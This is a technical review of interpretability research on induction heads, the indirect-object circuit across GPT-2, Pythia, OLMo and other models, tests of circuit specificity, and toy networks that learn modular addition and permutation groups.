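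In their main ablations, Olsson and colleagues ran each model once to record where every head attended, then removed a head while forcing the others to keep their recorded attention. A previous-token head contributes to the induction circuit by changing where the induction head attends, and this procedure preserves that effect even when the previous-token head is removed. The results therefore show that induction heads matter in small models, but they don't test the link between the two heads.

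Ablating every head in the large models would have taken too much compute, so the evidence there is that two changes happened at the same time. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, induction heads appeared and in-context learning rose abruptly, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error). This happened in models of very different sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a common cause is harder to rule out. The models may have learned at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other combinations that also improve prediction. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 saved checkpoints each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

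### Other ways to produce the same pattern

In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of the second induction algorithm, which they call pointer arithmetic. When the model reaches the second "lamp", an earlier head attends to the first one and copies its position, not its identity, into position 5. The induction head shifts this pointer from position 1 to position 2, attends there, and copies "river" as before. The attention and output can match those of the documented circuit, but this circuit uses no previous-token head, and the crucial information enters the induction head through its query instead of its keys. This algorithm is only possible in models that store each token's position in the same list of numbers as its content. GPT-2 does this, but the models Olsson and colleagues trained do not.

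They built another alternative themselves. In their "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key of every position with the key of the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the mixing weight σ(α), which lies between 0 and 1. When it is low, the key at "river" comes mostly from "lamp", so one head can do what usually takes two. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier. The experiment supports Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction drives in-context learning. It also means that a researcher looking for a previous-token head in such a model might never find one.

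A head can also match by meaning. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. When Olsson and colleagues gave the model the same sentence in English, French and German, this head attended to the earlier translation of the word that came next, even where the word order differed. Its output did not always directly make the correct translation more likely, and they guessed that later layers process it further. Another head scored 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying. They tested it on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line contains a month or a colour, and whether it contains an animal or a fruit. The head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to the correct earlier positions.

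Olsson and colleagues offered two explanations for why these heads also copy random tokens. The heads may run one general algorithm that matches similar things, with identical tokens as the simplest case. Or they may have two routes, a token-level one that uses the words directly and a concept-level one that uses what earlier layers have computed about them. In that case, the random-token test would mostly measure the token-level route, because a random sequence has no overall meaning for earlier layers to extract. A researcher might then correctly label a head an induction head but be wrong about what it matches in an ordinary document.

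These alternatives don't make the documented circuit unlikely in a conventional transformer. Gonon and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of random vectors in which the last vector was correlated with one earlier vector, and the model had to output the vector that followed that earlier one. The sequence contained no other clue to the answer. Whenever a model solved the task, previous-token heads and induction heads appeared as the error dropped, with the previous-token heads always in an earlier layer. This held for models with 2 to 32 layers and for two standard designs.

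Gonon and colleagues then froze the attention layers of a trained model and retrained only its input and output on images of handwritten characters. The model learned the new task quickly, which suggests that the circuit is not specific to its original training data. The study is good evidence that training tends to produce the two-head solution when a task requires matching and has no shortcut. It is weaker evidence about any particular head in a language model, because natural text allows many shortcuts.

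### Induction without attention heads

In place of attention, Mamba carries a running state *h* from token to token and updates it at each position:

$$h_i = F_a(c_i) \circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

The first term determines how much of the old state to keep, and the second adds new information. Both depend on *c*<sub>i</sub>, a mixture of the current token and the few before it that Mamba computes with a convolution.

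Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a Mamba model of 130 million parameters with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same dataset. They trained sparse autoencoders on both models and searched for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with each Pythia feature. The average correlation was 0.74, close to the 0.76 for a second Pythia model trained from another random seed. Individual neurons showed almost no correspondence. The agreement between features is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly simple features that respond to a single token.

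Their circuit analysis found that induction in Mamba has a structure analogous to the transformer circuit, with one consistent difference. Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late. If "river" follows "lamp", information about "lamp" enters the state while the model is processing "river". The local convolution causes this delay. In a transformer, a previous-token head also places information about a token one position later, but it uses attention, so a search for attention heads would not find Mamba's mechanism.

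It is therefore reasonable to say that Mamba uses an induction algorithm, although the evidence is a qualitative analysis of one small model. Mamba may still be worse at induction than a transformer. On the task designed by Gonon and colleagues, structured state-space models, the broad family that includes Mamba, did substantially worse than transformers with similar training budgets.

### Matching without copying

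A head can have the attention pattern of an induction head without copying the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues found a few such heads in their models with more than 16 layers. The heads attended to the right token (high prefix-matching scores) but did not promote it (negative copying scores). Several recent counts of induction heads use only attention scores, so they would include heads like these.

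Chen and colleagues tested how much is lost by measuring attention alone, in an unusual setting. They wanted to know which training documents cause induction heads to form. For each document, they estimated how much a given head would change if that document had slightly more weight in training. To do so, they needed a probe, a number that expresses how well the head performs induction. Their main probe measures the head's direct contribution to the correct token:

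$$f = \sum_t r_t \cdot u_{y_t}$$

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, *r*<sub>t</sub> is the head's output at position *t*, and *u*<sub>y</sub> is the direction in the model's activations that raises the logit of token *y*. A head scores well only if it both attends to the right position and writes the right token.

They checked the estimates by retraining Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They duplicated or removed the documents with the highest estimates, which made up at most 10 per cent of the training samples in the period studied. Duplicating these documents made induction heads form sooner, and removing them delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating or removing randomly chosen documents had no such effect. The most influential documents were full of repetition, including XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings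 such as "AczgAczgAczg".

When Chen and colleagues replaced the main probe with one that measured only prefix matching, the documents it selected were less effective at promoting induction heads. They concluded that the output-value part matters for identifying training data that promote these heads. This is direct evidence that the attention pattern captures only part of what makes an induction head, although they compared ways of choosing training data, not ways of labelling heads in a finished model.

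Another of their results favours the simpler score. When they ablated the main induction head in Pythia-14M, the drop in the correct token's logit closely tracked the head's prefix-matching score during training, and both measures responded in the same way when the training data changed. Attention can therefore be a good guide to how strongly a head contributes if the head is already known to copy, but it is a less reliable guide to what an unknown head does.

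In the retraining experiments, in-context learning improved when induction heads became stronger and worsened when they became weaker. This is causal evidence, but only for small models, and changing the amount of repetitive text could affect in-context learning in other ways. The experiments don't establish whether induction heads explain how large models learn a new task from examples in the prompt.

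### Tests of the mechanism claim

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether attention is enough to explain what happens inside a model (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The philosophers Millière and Buckner argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (2024) that it is not. They say a mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts of a system and how they affect one another, and that the way to establish this is to change one part while holding the others fixed. An attention pattern is an observation of one part, so by itself it doesn't show how that part affects the others.

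The most direct experiment on the induction circuit is to remove what the previous-token head contributes to the induction head's keys while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If the model uses the documented circuit, the induction head should stop attending to "river". Removing the contributions of randomly chosen earlier heads should have much less effect. Ablating the whole previous-token head is less informative, because other components may use its output for unrelated purposes.

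Swapping two records gives an even more specific prediction. In the example, position 2 holds the record "lamp" and position 4 holds "seven". If the researcher exchanges them, the documented circuit should attend from the final "lamp" to position 4 and promote "moss", which is the wrong answer. A pointer-arithmetic circuit should be unaffected and still promote "river". Millière and Buckner take from theories of representation the condition that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. The swap can test whether the records meet this condition, because it gives position 4 a false record of what came before it and shows whether the model acts on that record.

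The researcher should repeat these experiments on the kind of text where the model's behavior needs explaining, since a head that matches identical tokens in a random sequence may match tokens by meaning in an email. If the model has feed-forward layers, they may also carry the record to the induction head indirectly, so a weak direct link between the two heads would not refute the claimed mechanism.

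A final test measures how much of a head's effect the description captures. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported one in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer attention-only transformers, he replaced a head's real attention with an idealised version and calculated how much of the increase in error from ablating the head this avoided. For example, if ablation raised the error from 3.00 to 3.20 but the idealised version raised it only to 3.07, the description would capture 65 per cent of the head's effect.

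Attending only to the preceding token recovered 99 per cent of the previous-token head's effect. Attending to exact matches of one token, and to the first token of the text, recovered about 65 per cent of the induction head's effect, and including matches of two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points. About a quarter of the induction head's effect remained unexplained in one of the simplest models that can have such a head. If a head in a larger model passes all of these tests, a researcher can say that it uses the documented mechanism, but would need a similar measurement to say how much of the head's effect the mechanism explains.

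## Does a familiar component do the same job in the new model?

Researchers have tested claims about a component's role most often on the Mary-and-John task. Its technical name is indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the sentence's indirect object. The circuit that performs this task in GPT-2 small is so well known that GPT-5 outlined it when asked, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports.

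### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit works by elimination. It detects that "John" occurs twice, steers attention away from John, and copies the remaining name. Wang and colleagues identified seven types of head, each with its own part in this process.

| Head type | Where it acts and what it attends to | What it contributes | Main heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | At the token after the first "John", attends to "John" | Leaves a record that the induction heads use | 2 |
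| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attends to the first | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where | 2 |
| Induction | At the second "John", attends to the token after the first | Sends the same signal by another route | 2 |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | At the end, attends to the second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from John | 4 |
| Name mover | At the end, attends mainly to "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" | 3 |
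| Negative name mover | At the end, attends mainly to "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" | 2 |
| Backup name mover | At the end, attends to various names | Takes over the copying if the name movers are gone | 8 |

Most of the evidence for these roles comes from path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to certain later components while everything else receives its usual input. When Wang and colleagues patched the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to John and less to Mary.

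They also tested what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. They replaced these heads' output with output from sentences in which the position signal was different. This lowered the model's preference for "Mary" by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Output from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore pass on the position of the first "John", not the name. Copying a token is one of the two behaviours that identify an induction head, but this task doesn't use it.

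A claim about roles should also help us predict when the model will fail. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again before John hands over the milk, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the increase. They conceded that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

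### The same task in three larger models

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for the same types of head in three newer models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are conventional transformers trained on different collections of text. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. All three almost always give Mary a higher probability than John.

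Xu picked heads by their attention patterns, for example the five that attended most selectively to "Mary" from the end of the sentence, and replaced their output with its average. As a control, he removed the same number of heads from the same layers in ten random draws. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation of the ten draws in brackets where he reports them.

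| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover-like | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition-like | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

The heads that mattered most were previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition-like heads in OLMo and name-mover-like heads in OLMoE. Removing the name-mover-like heads from Pythia raised accuracy by 7 points, whereas a researcher who knew the GPT-2 circuit would have expected accuracy to collapse. The rise is only about one standard deviation above what random removals produced, so it shows that Pythia can do without these heads but not that they do harm.

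The 82-point drop in Pythia is too large to be chance, although the ten-draw comparison does not cover previous-token heads. The drop is also not just the result of general damage to the model, since removing the same heads did not affect Pythia's accuracy at completing a date range with a later year.

That was one of three further tasks. The others were continuing an ordered series, such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. For each task, Xu selected heads by the attention pattern the task seemed to require.

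| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Heads attending to the start year: −69 | Start-year heads: −1, but the model's margin for a later year shrinks | Previous-token heads: −6; start-year heads: −5 |
| Next in series | Heads selected for attention to the current item: −38; previous-token heads: −28 | Current-item heads: −81 | Previous-token heads: −58; current-item heads: −2 |
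| Who lives where | Heads attending to the right city: +37 | Previous-token heads: −32; city heads: −27 | Previous-token heads: −38; city heads: −9 |

The strangest result came from Pythia, where removing five heads raised accuracy by 37 points. Four of the five mostly attend to the first token, whatever the text is about, and attend much less to the right city. Removing any one of the five raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. Xu then excluded heads of this kind and selected five others, and removing those lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same filter failed in OLMo, where the task needs some of the heads that mostly attend to the first token. Xu recommends removing each selected head individually, because removing them as a group can hide that some help and others hinder.

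Xu concludes that no two of these twelve combinations of task and model share the same most important type of head with a comparable effect. His own results cast doubt on this, because previous-token heads were the most important type in both OLMo and OLMoE on the city task, with drops of 32 and 38 points. Some of the other results are weak evidence. For example, all five heads behind the 81-point drop in OLMo are in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer caused an average drop of 58 points. He also suggests that mixture-of-experts models build many abilities on previous-token heads, but he bases this on three tasks in one model, and on the later-year task their effect was only one point larger than that of the start-year heads.

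### How much Xu's results can bear

The study is a single-author preprint that covers one training run of each model, and one of its claims looks wrong. Xu says that GPT-2 small, the model in which the circuit was discovered, fails the task. He reports that its top prediction is the right name for only 13 per cent of prompts and that it ranks the right name above the wrong one for 57 per cent, barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues found that it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time across 100,000 sentences.

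*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) independently reports that the first word GPT-2 small produced was the right name on 79.7 per cent of 300 prompts. This is a stricter measure than ranking the right name above the other, and the result is still far above 13 per cent.

Wording may explain part of the gap. GPT-2 small failed 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. But wording seems unlikely to lower a preference from 99 per cent to 57 per cent when the sentences have nearly the same form. A fault in the set-up seems more likely. For instance, Xu chose names that are single tokens in the vocabularies of his three main models, and GPT-2 may split some of them. Such an error would not affect the results for those three models, but the possibility is a reason to replicate the study.

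Moghadasi and Ghaderi also nearly made a false claim about a component's role. A sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-2 small, which a public database labels as being about cryptographic keys, was active in 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. This suggested that the wrong sense of "keys" was causing the model to fail. But removing the feature from the "keys" prompts didn't prevent the failures, and accuracy went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent.

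A more serious problem for Xu's interpretation is that removing heads is a poor test when a model has backups. GPT-2 small lost only 5 per cent of its margin between the names when Wang and colleagues removed all its name movers, so that test alone would make those heads look dispensable. Pythia shows signs of having backups too. It lost 33 points without its S-inhibition-like heads, but 53 without both those and the name-mover-like heads, and it then preferred "John" on average. The name-mover-like heads therefore seem to contribute, at least when other routes are damaged. This fits better with the finding by Tigges and colleagues that the expected heads accounted for most of the last step in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

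The result also depends on the measure. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition-like heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the average margin between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Heads with this attention pattern therefore affected the choice between the names in all three models, as measured by accuracy or the margin, but the models differed in which heads were necessary.

The labels are also uncertain, because Xu assigned them from attention patterns alone. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are named for changing where the name movers attend, and he did not test whether the heads he gave that label do the same. He also did not look for duplicate-token heads, whose presence could explain why removing induction heads had so little effect. The results are good evidence that a researcher can't infer a head's importance from its type, but weaker evidence that the three models use different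 algorithms.

### Components that every task needs

Even if ablating a component hurts performance more than removing random components does, we can't tell from that alone whether the component does a particular job or the model relies on it for everything.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every attention head and feed-forward layer by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10 per cent. The task's circuit was the set of components kept in at least half of the examples. They then removed each task's circuit and tested the model on all six tasks.

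If Δ<sub>A</sub><sup>B</sup> is the drop in accuracy on task *A* after removing the circuit for task *B*, and there are *n* tasks, the specificity gap for *A* is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy at addition by 60 points and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points. A circuit specific to addition should have a large gap.

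Li and Subramani ran their whole analysis with two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effect of patching each component without patching them one by one. They also repeated the analysis with single neurons from the feed-forward layers.

| Unit | Method | Median share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
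| Heads and feed-forward layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were stable from one example to the next, and on most tasks removing them hurt performance more than removing random components of the same kinds. But removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own. Few of a task's neurons recurred from one example to the next, but removing them did much more harm than removing another task's neurons. The exception was the Mary-and-John task, where removing the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged.

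The result applies less to the catalogue's attention heads than it may seem. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG produced circuits that consisted almost entirely of feed-forward layers, which a model can be expected to need for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward layers and three of them attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the first token. The other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the task, and a researcher who studied only one task could easily give such heads a misleadingly specific label.

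Some components mattered mainly for addition. When Li and Subramani removed the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to the circuit it was being compared with, the model lost 95 per cent of its accuracy at addition and 25 per cent on other tasks. Addition was the only task that showed this pattern.

A matched-random control can't show whether a component is specific to one task, because removing a component that every task needs also hurts performance more than removing a matched random one. To test for specificity, researchers can run the same ablation on an unrelated task that the model can also do.

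The two discovery methods also found different circuits. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For the same task in the same model, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If a circuit extracted from a new model doesn't resemble the published one, the difference may therefore come from the discovery method rather than the model.

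### Where roles have carried over

The best evidence for transfer comes from within the GPT-2 family. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) used path patching, working backwards from the output, to trace the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. It found every type of head from the original circuit.

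One type of head plays a different role in the two models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, "Mary". GPT-2 Medium has one active head of this type, which attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John", the wrong answer. This head had the largest effect on the model's preference between the two names. In both models, heads of this type lower the score of whatever they attend to, so a test for that behavior would give them the same label.

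Merullo and colleagues then asked whether the model uses the same heads for a different task. The prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Of the 32 heads that mattered most, 25 (78 per cent) were also in the Mary-and-John circuit, including the main heads that copy the answer. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours more or less indiscriminately, and disrupting them improved the model's answers slightly.

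If these heads could do for colours what they do for names, making them attend to the two wrong colours should correct the model's errors. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover to do this, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent and the model made no new mistakes.

This repair is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had to specify which answers were wrong. The negative mover lowers the score of anything it attends to, so aiming it at wrong answers was bound to help. Correcting the attention of the inhibition heads alone is a better test. It raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent and made the copying heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit in GPT-2 small. This is strong evidence that the link between the two types of head works in the same way on a task other than the one where it was first described.

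Li and Subramani object that a 78 per cent overlap need not mean a shared algorithm, since every task may need the shared components. Results from Merullo and colleagues partly answer this objection. In the circuit they traced for the later-year task, only 3 of the 18 components were also in the Mary-and-John circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital shared 4 of its 16 components with the Mary-and-John circuit, all of them heads that copy the answer. Neither circuit used the inhibition heads, so at least those heads are not needed for every task.

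Larger models seem to reuse fewer of the same heads across tasks. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads were the same for the name and colour tasks, and in GPT-2 XL none were. Merullo and colleagues checked what the XL heads from the name task did during the colour task. Four still copied tokens and one still acted as a negative mover, although they were not among the most important heads for that task. Larger models may have more heads that can do the same job.

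In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, chooses the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Smaller Chinchilla models can't do this task, so there was no known circuit from them to look for in the large one, and the study tests only whether the methods for finding circuits transfer. The methods worked, and out of more than 5,000 heads and feed-forward layers, the researchers found 45 whose outputs, when patched together, accounted for nearly all of the model's performance.

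Lieberum and colleagues found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Name movers do much the same with names, so someone who started from the catalogue would probably have recognised the pattern. Explaining how the heads find the right letter was harder. For ordinary questions labelled A to D, they seemed to identify the letter by its position in the list, but this explained only part of their behaviour when the researchers replaced the labels with random letters.

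A model's design may also affect how many heads share a role. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. On the Mary-and-John task, removing one head eliminated at least 80 per cent of each Qwen model's preference for the right name, whereas the same loss in the Pythia models required removing two to five heads. He infers that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in fewer heads.

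However, the critical head in the two larger Qwen models is in the first layer, where it can only draw on the raw tokens. Removing that layer's heads also badly damaged the models' recall of facts. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which can't rule out that these models need their first layer for everything. The two families also differ in their training data and much else. He may well have found a general weak point rather than the location of the indirect-object circuit.

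### Do induction heads explain learning from examples?

Much of the interest in induction heads comes from the claim that they are how language models learn a new task from examples in the prompt. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a capable model follows the examples and outputs "pain", the French word for bread. An induction head could not produce this by copying, because "pain" does not appear in the prompt.

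Olsson and colleagues gathered evidence about a model's ability to predict a text better as the text goes on, which is broader than learning from examples. A model can improve its predictions just by picking up names and phrases along the way, so their results don't settle whether induction heads also drive learning from examples.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested the claim in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by removing the small share of heads with the highest induction scores. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32 per cent, to near random guessing. On ordinary language tasks, the models then did little better with examples in the prompt than without them.

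In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task itself, such as "translate into French", rather than a token to copy. Some heads show signs of both types, so removing one type may remove part of the other. After accounting for this overlap in 12 models, they found that learning from examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models.

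Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training. This could reconcile the two studies. If some of the heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed still had the induction signature but had acquired another function, removing them would hurt performance for a reason that has little to do with induction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model develop the function-vector mechanism. If so, induction heads would matter to how in-context learning arises but less to how the finished model does it.

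Some later work uses "in-context learning" to mean a much simpler ability. Venkatesh reports an in-context learning loss for his models, but he tests whether they can complete a repeated pair of random tokens. Removing two to six heads was enough to disable this ability in the Qwen models, while the two larger Pythia models took 22 and 28 removals. These figures measure copying, so they don't bear on the dispute. To make the stronger claim about a new model, a researcher would have to remove the induction heads that are not also function-vector heads, separately remove the function-vector heads that are not also induction heads, and compare both with random removals on tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

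## Can a wrong explanation borrowed from an earlier model pass its tests?

A wrong explanation borrowed from an earlier model can pass its tests. The clearest case comes from networks so small that researchers can run them on every possible input. In 2023, researchers took an explanation of how one network adds numbers and extended it to networks that combine permutations. The extended explanation passed the same kinds of test as the original. Two later teams built networks to the same design and concluded that the explanation misdescribes or omits the central step.

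### Adding on a clock

Modular addition wraps round as hours do, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113. The model saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs in training and learned to answer the rest correctly.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. On a 12-hour clock each hour covers 30°, so 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°. The network stores the cosine and sine of these angles and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

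$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B, \qquad \sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

For 8 + 6, the cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and the sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and that point. The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

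A lead of 0.13 is small, and on a circle with 113 numbers the runner-up would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes. On a second clock where each hour covers 150°, 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives the right answer 2 and every other answer at most 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles, so its score for an answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* is roughly

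$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

where α<sub>k</sub> is the weight given to each circle.

The evidence for this network is strong. Cosines of this form explained 95 per cent of the variation in its output scores. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle, were enough to reproduce the weights leading from its 512 neurons to the answers with an error below 0.55 per cent. Those weights could have used up to 113 independent directions. Most neurons were close to sums of products like those in the identities. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

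### From addition to permutations

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether networks use the same method for related tasks. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which every operation can be undone and doing any two in a row is equivalent to a single operation in the set. The paper's main example was the group of 120 permutations of five items. The network receives two permutations, *a* and *b*, and has to name the single permutation, *ab*, that has the same effect as doing both.

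This network is simpler than a transformer. Each of its 128 hidden neurons adds a number that depends on *a* to a number that depends on *b*, then applies a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. A final set of weights converts the neurons' activations into a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

Chughtai and colleagues used matrices to extend the clock to permutations. A rotation can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles. More generally, a representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two members. Permutations of five items have several representations, including the "sign" representation, which assigns each permutation either 1 or −1, and the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices.

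The proposed algorithm looks up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) and multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*). It then scores each candidate *c* by

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where *c*<sup>−1</sup> is the permutation that undoes *c* and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. When *c* is the right answer, undoing it cancels *ab* exactly. The product is then the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For rotations, the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is the angle covered by one step, so the clock is a special case of this algorithm.

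Chughtai and colleagues supported the claim with four kinds of evidence, mostly modelled on the evidence for the clock.

- The output scores should follow the traces. Traces from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores, and using only that part of the scores lowered the network's loss (its error on the task) by 70 per cent.
- The input and output weights should contain the matrices. The input weights could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, which are the 16 entries of the standard matrices and the single entry of the sign.
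- The neurons should compute the product. They fell into separate groups, 7 for the sign and 119 for the standard representation, with 2 always inactive. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices ρ(*ab*) from the neurons' activations almost exactly.
- Removing the product should do damage. Removing the standard ρ(*ab*) from the activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) components had no effect.

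Similar results held for seven groups in two kinds of network, although the representations the networks used varied from one training run to the next.

The third kind of evidence has a weak point. The ρ(*ab*) component accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variation in the standard neurons. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how the neurons do the multiplication in only one case, the sign representation, where the "matrices" are single numbers. They showed that the product of two 4 × 4 matrices could be read from the activations, but not that the network computes it by multiplying matrices.

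### The same networks, described with cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt this setup for permutations of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. It found that many neurons gave only a few distinct values, which corresponded to sets of permutations called cosets.

Of the 120 permutations of five items, 24 leave the fifth item in its place. Applying any two of these in succession also leaves it there, so the 24 form a subgroup, a smaller group within the full group of 120. The remaining 96 permutations fall into four sets of 24, according to where the fifth item ends up. The subgroup and these four sets are the subgroup's cosets. If we know which coset a permutation belongs to, we know where the fifth item ends up, but not which of the 24 permutations it is.

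The simplest case divides permutations into even and odd. A permutation is even if an even number of swaps produces it, and odd otherwise. Combining them works like adding even and odd numbers, so two odd permutations make an even one. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron whose left input is 1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one, while its right input has the opposite signs.

| Left permutation | Right permutation | Sum of inputs | Neuron's output after the ReLU | Combined permutation |
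|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

If the neuron fires, the combined permutation is odd. If it doesn't fire, the permutation could be odd or even, because the ReLU turns −2 into zero. A second neuron with all signs reversed fires in the odd case that this one misses, so the two outputs add up to 2 for every odd result and 0 for every even one.

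Other neurons work in the same way with smaller subgroups. A pair might both stay inactive exactly when the combined permutation moves a particular item to a particular place, so if either fires, the permutation doesn't make that move. For five items there are 25 combinations of item and place, and knowing which ones hold identifies the permutation.

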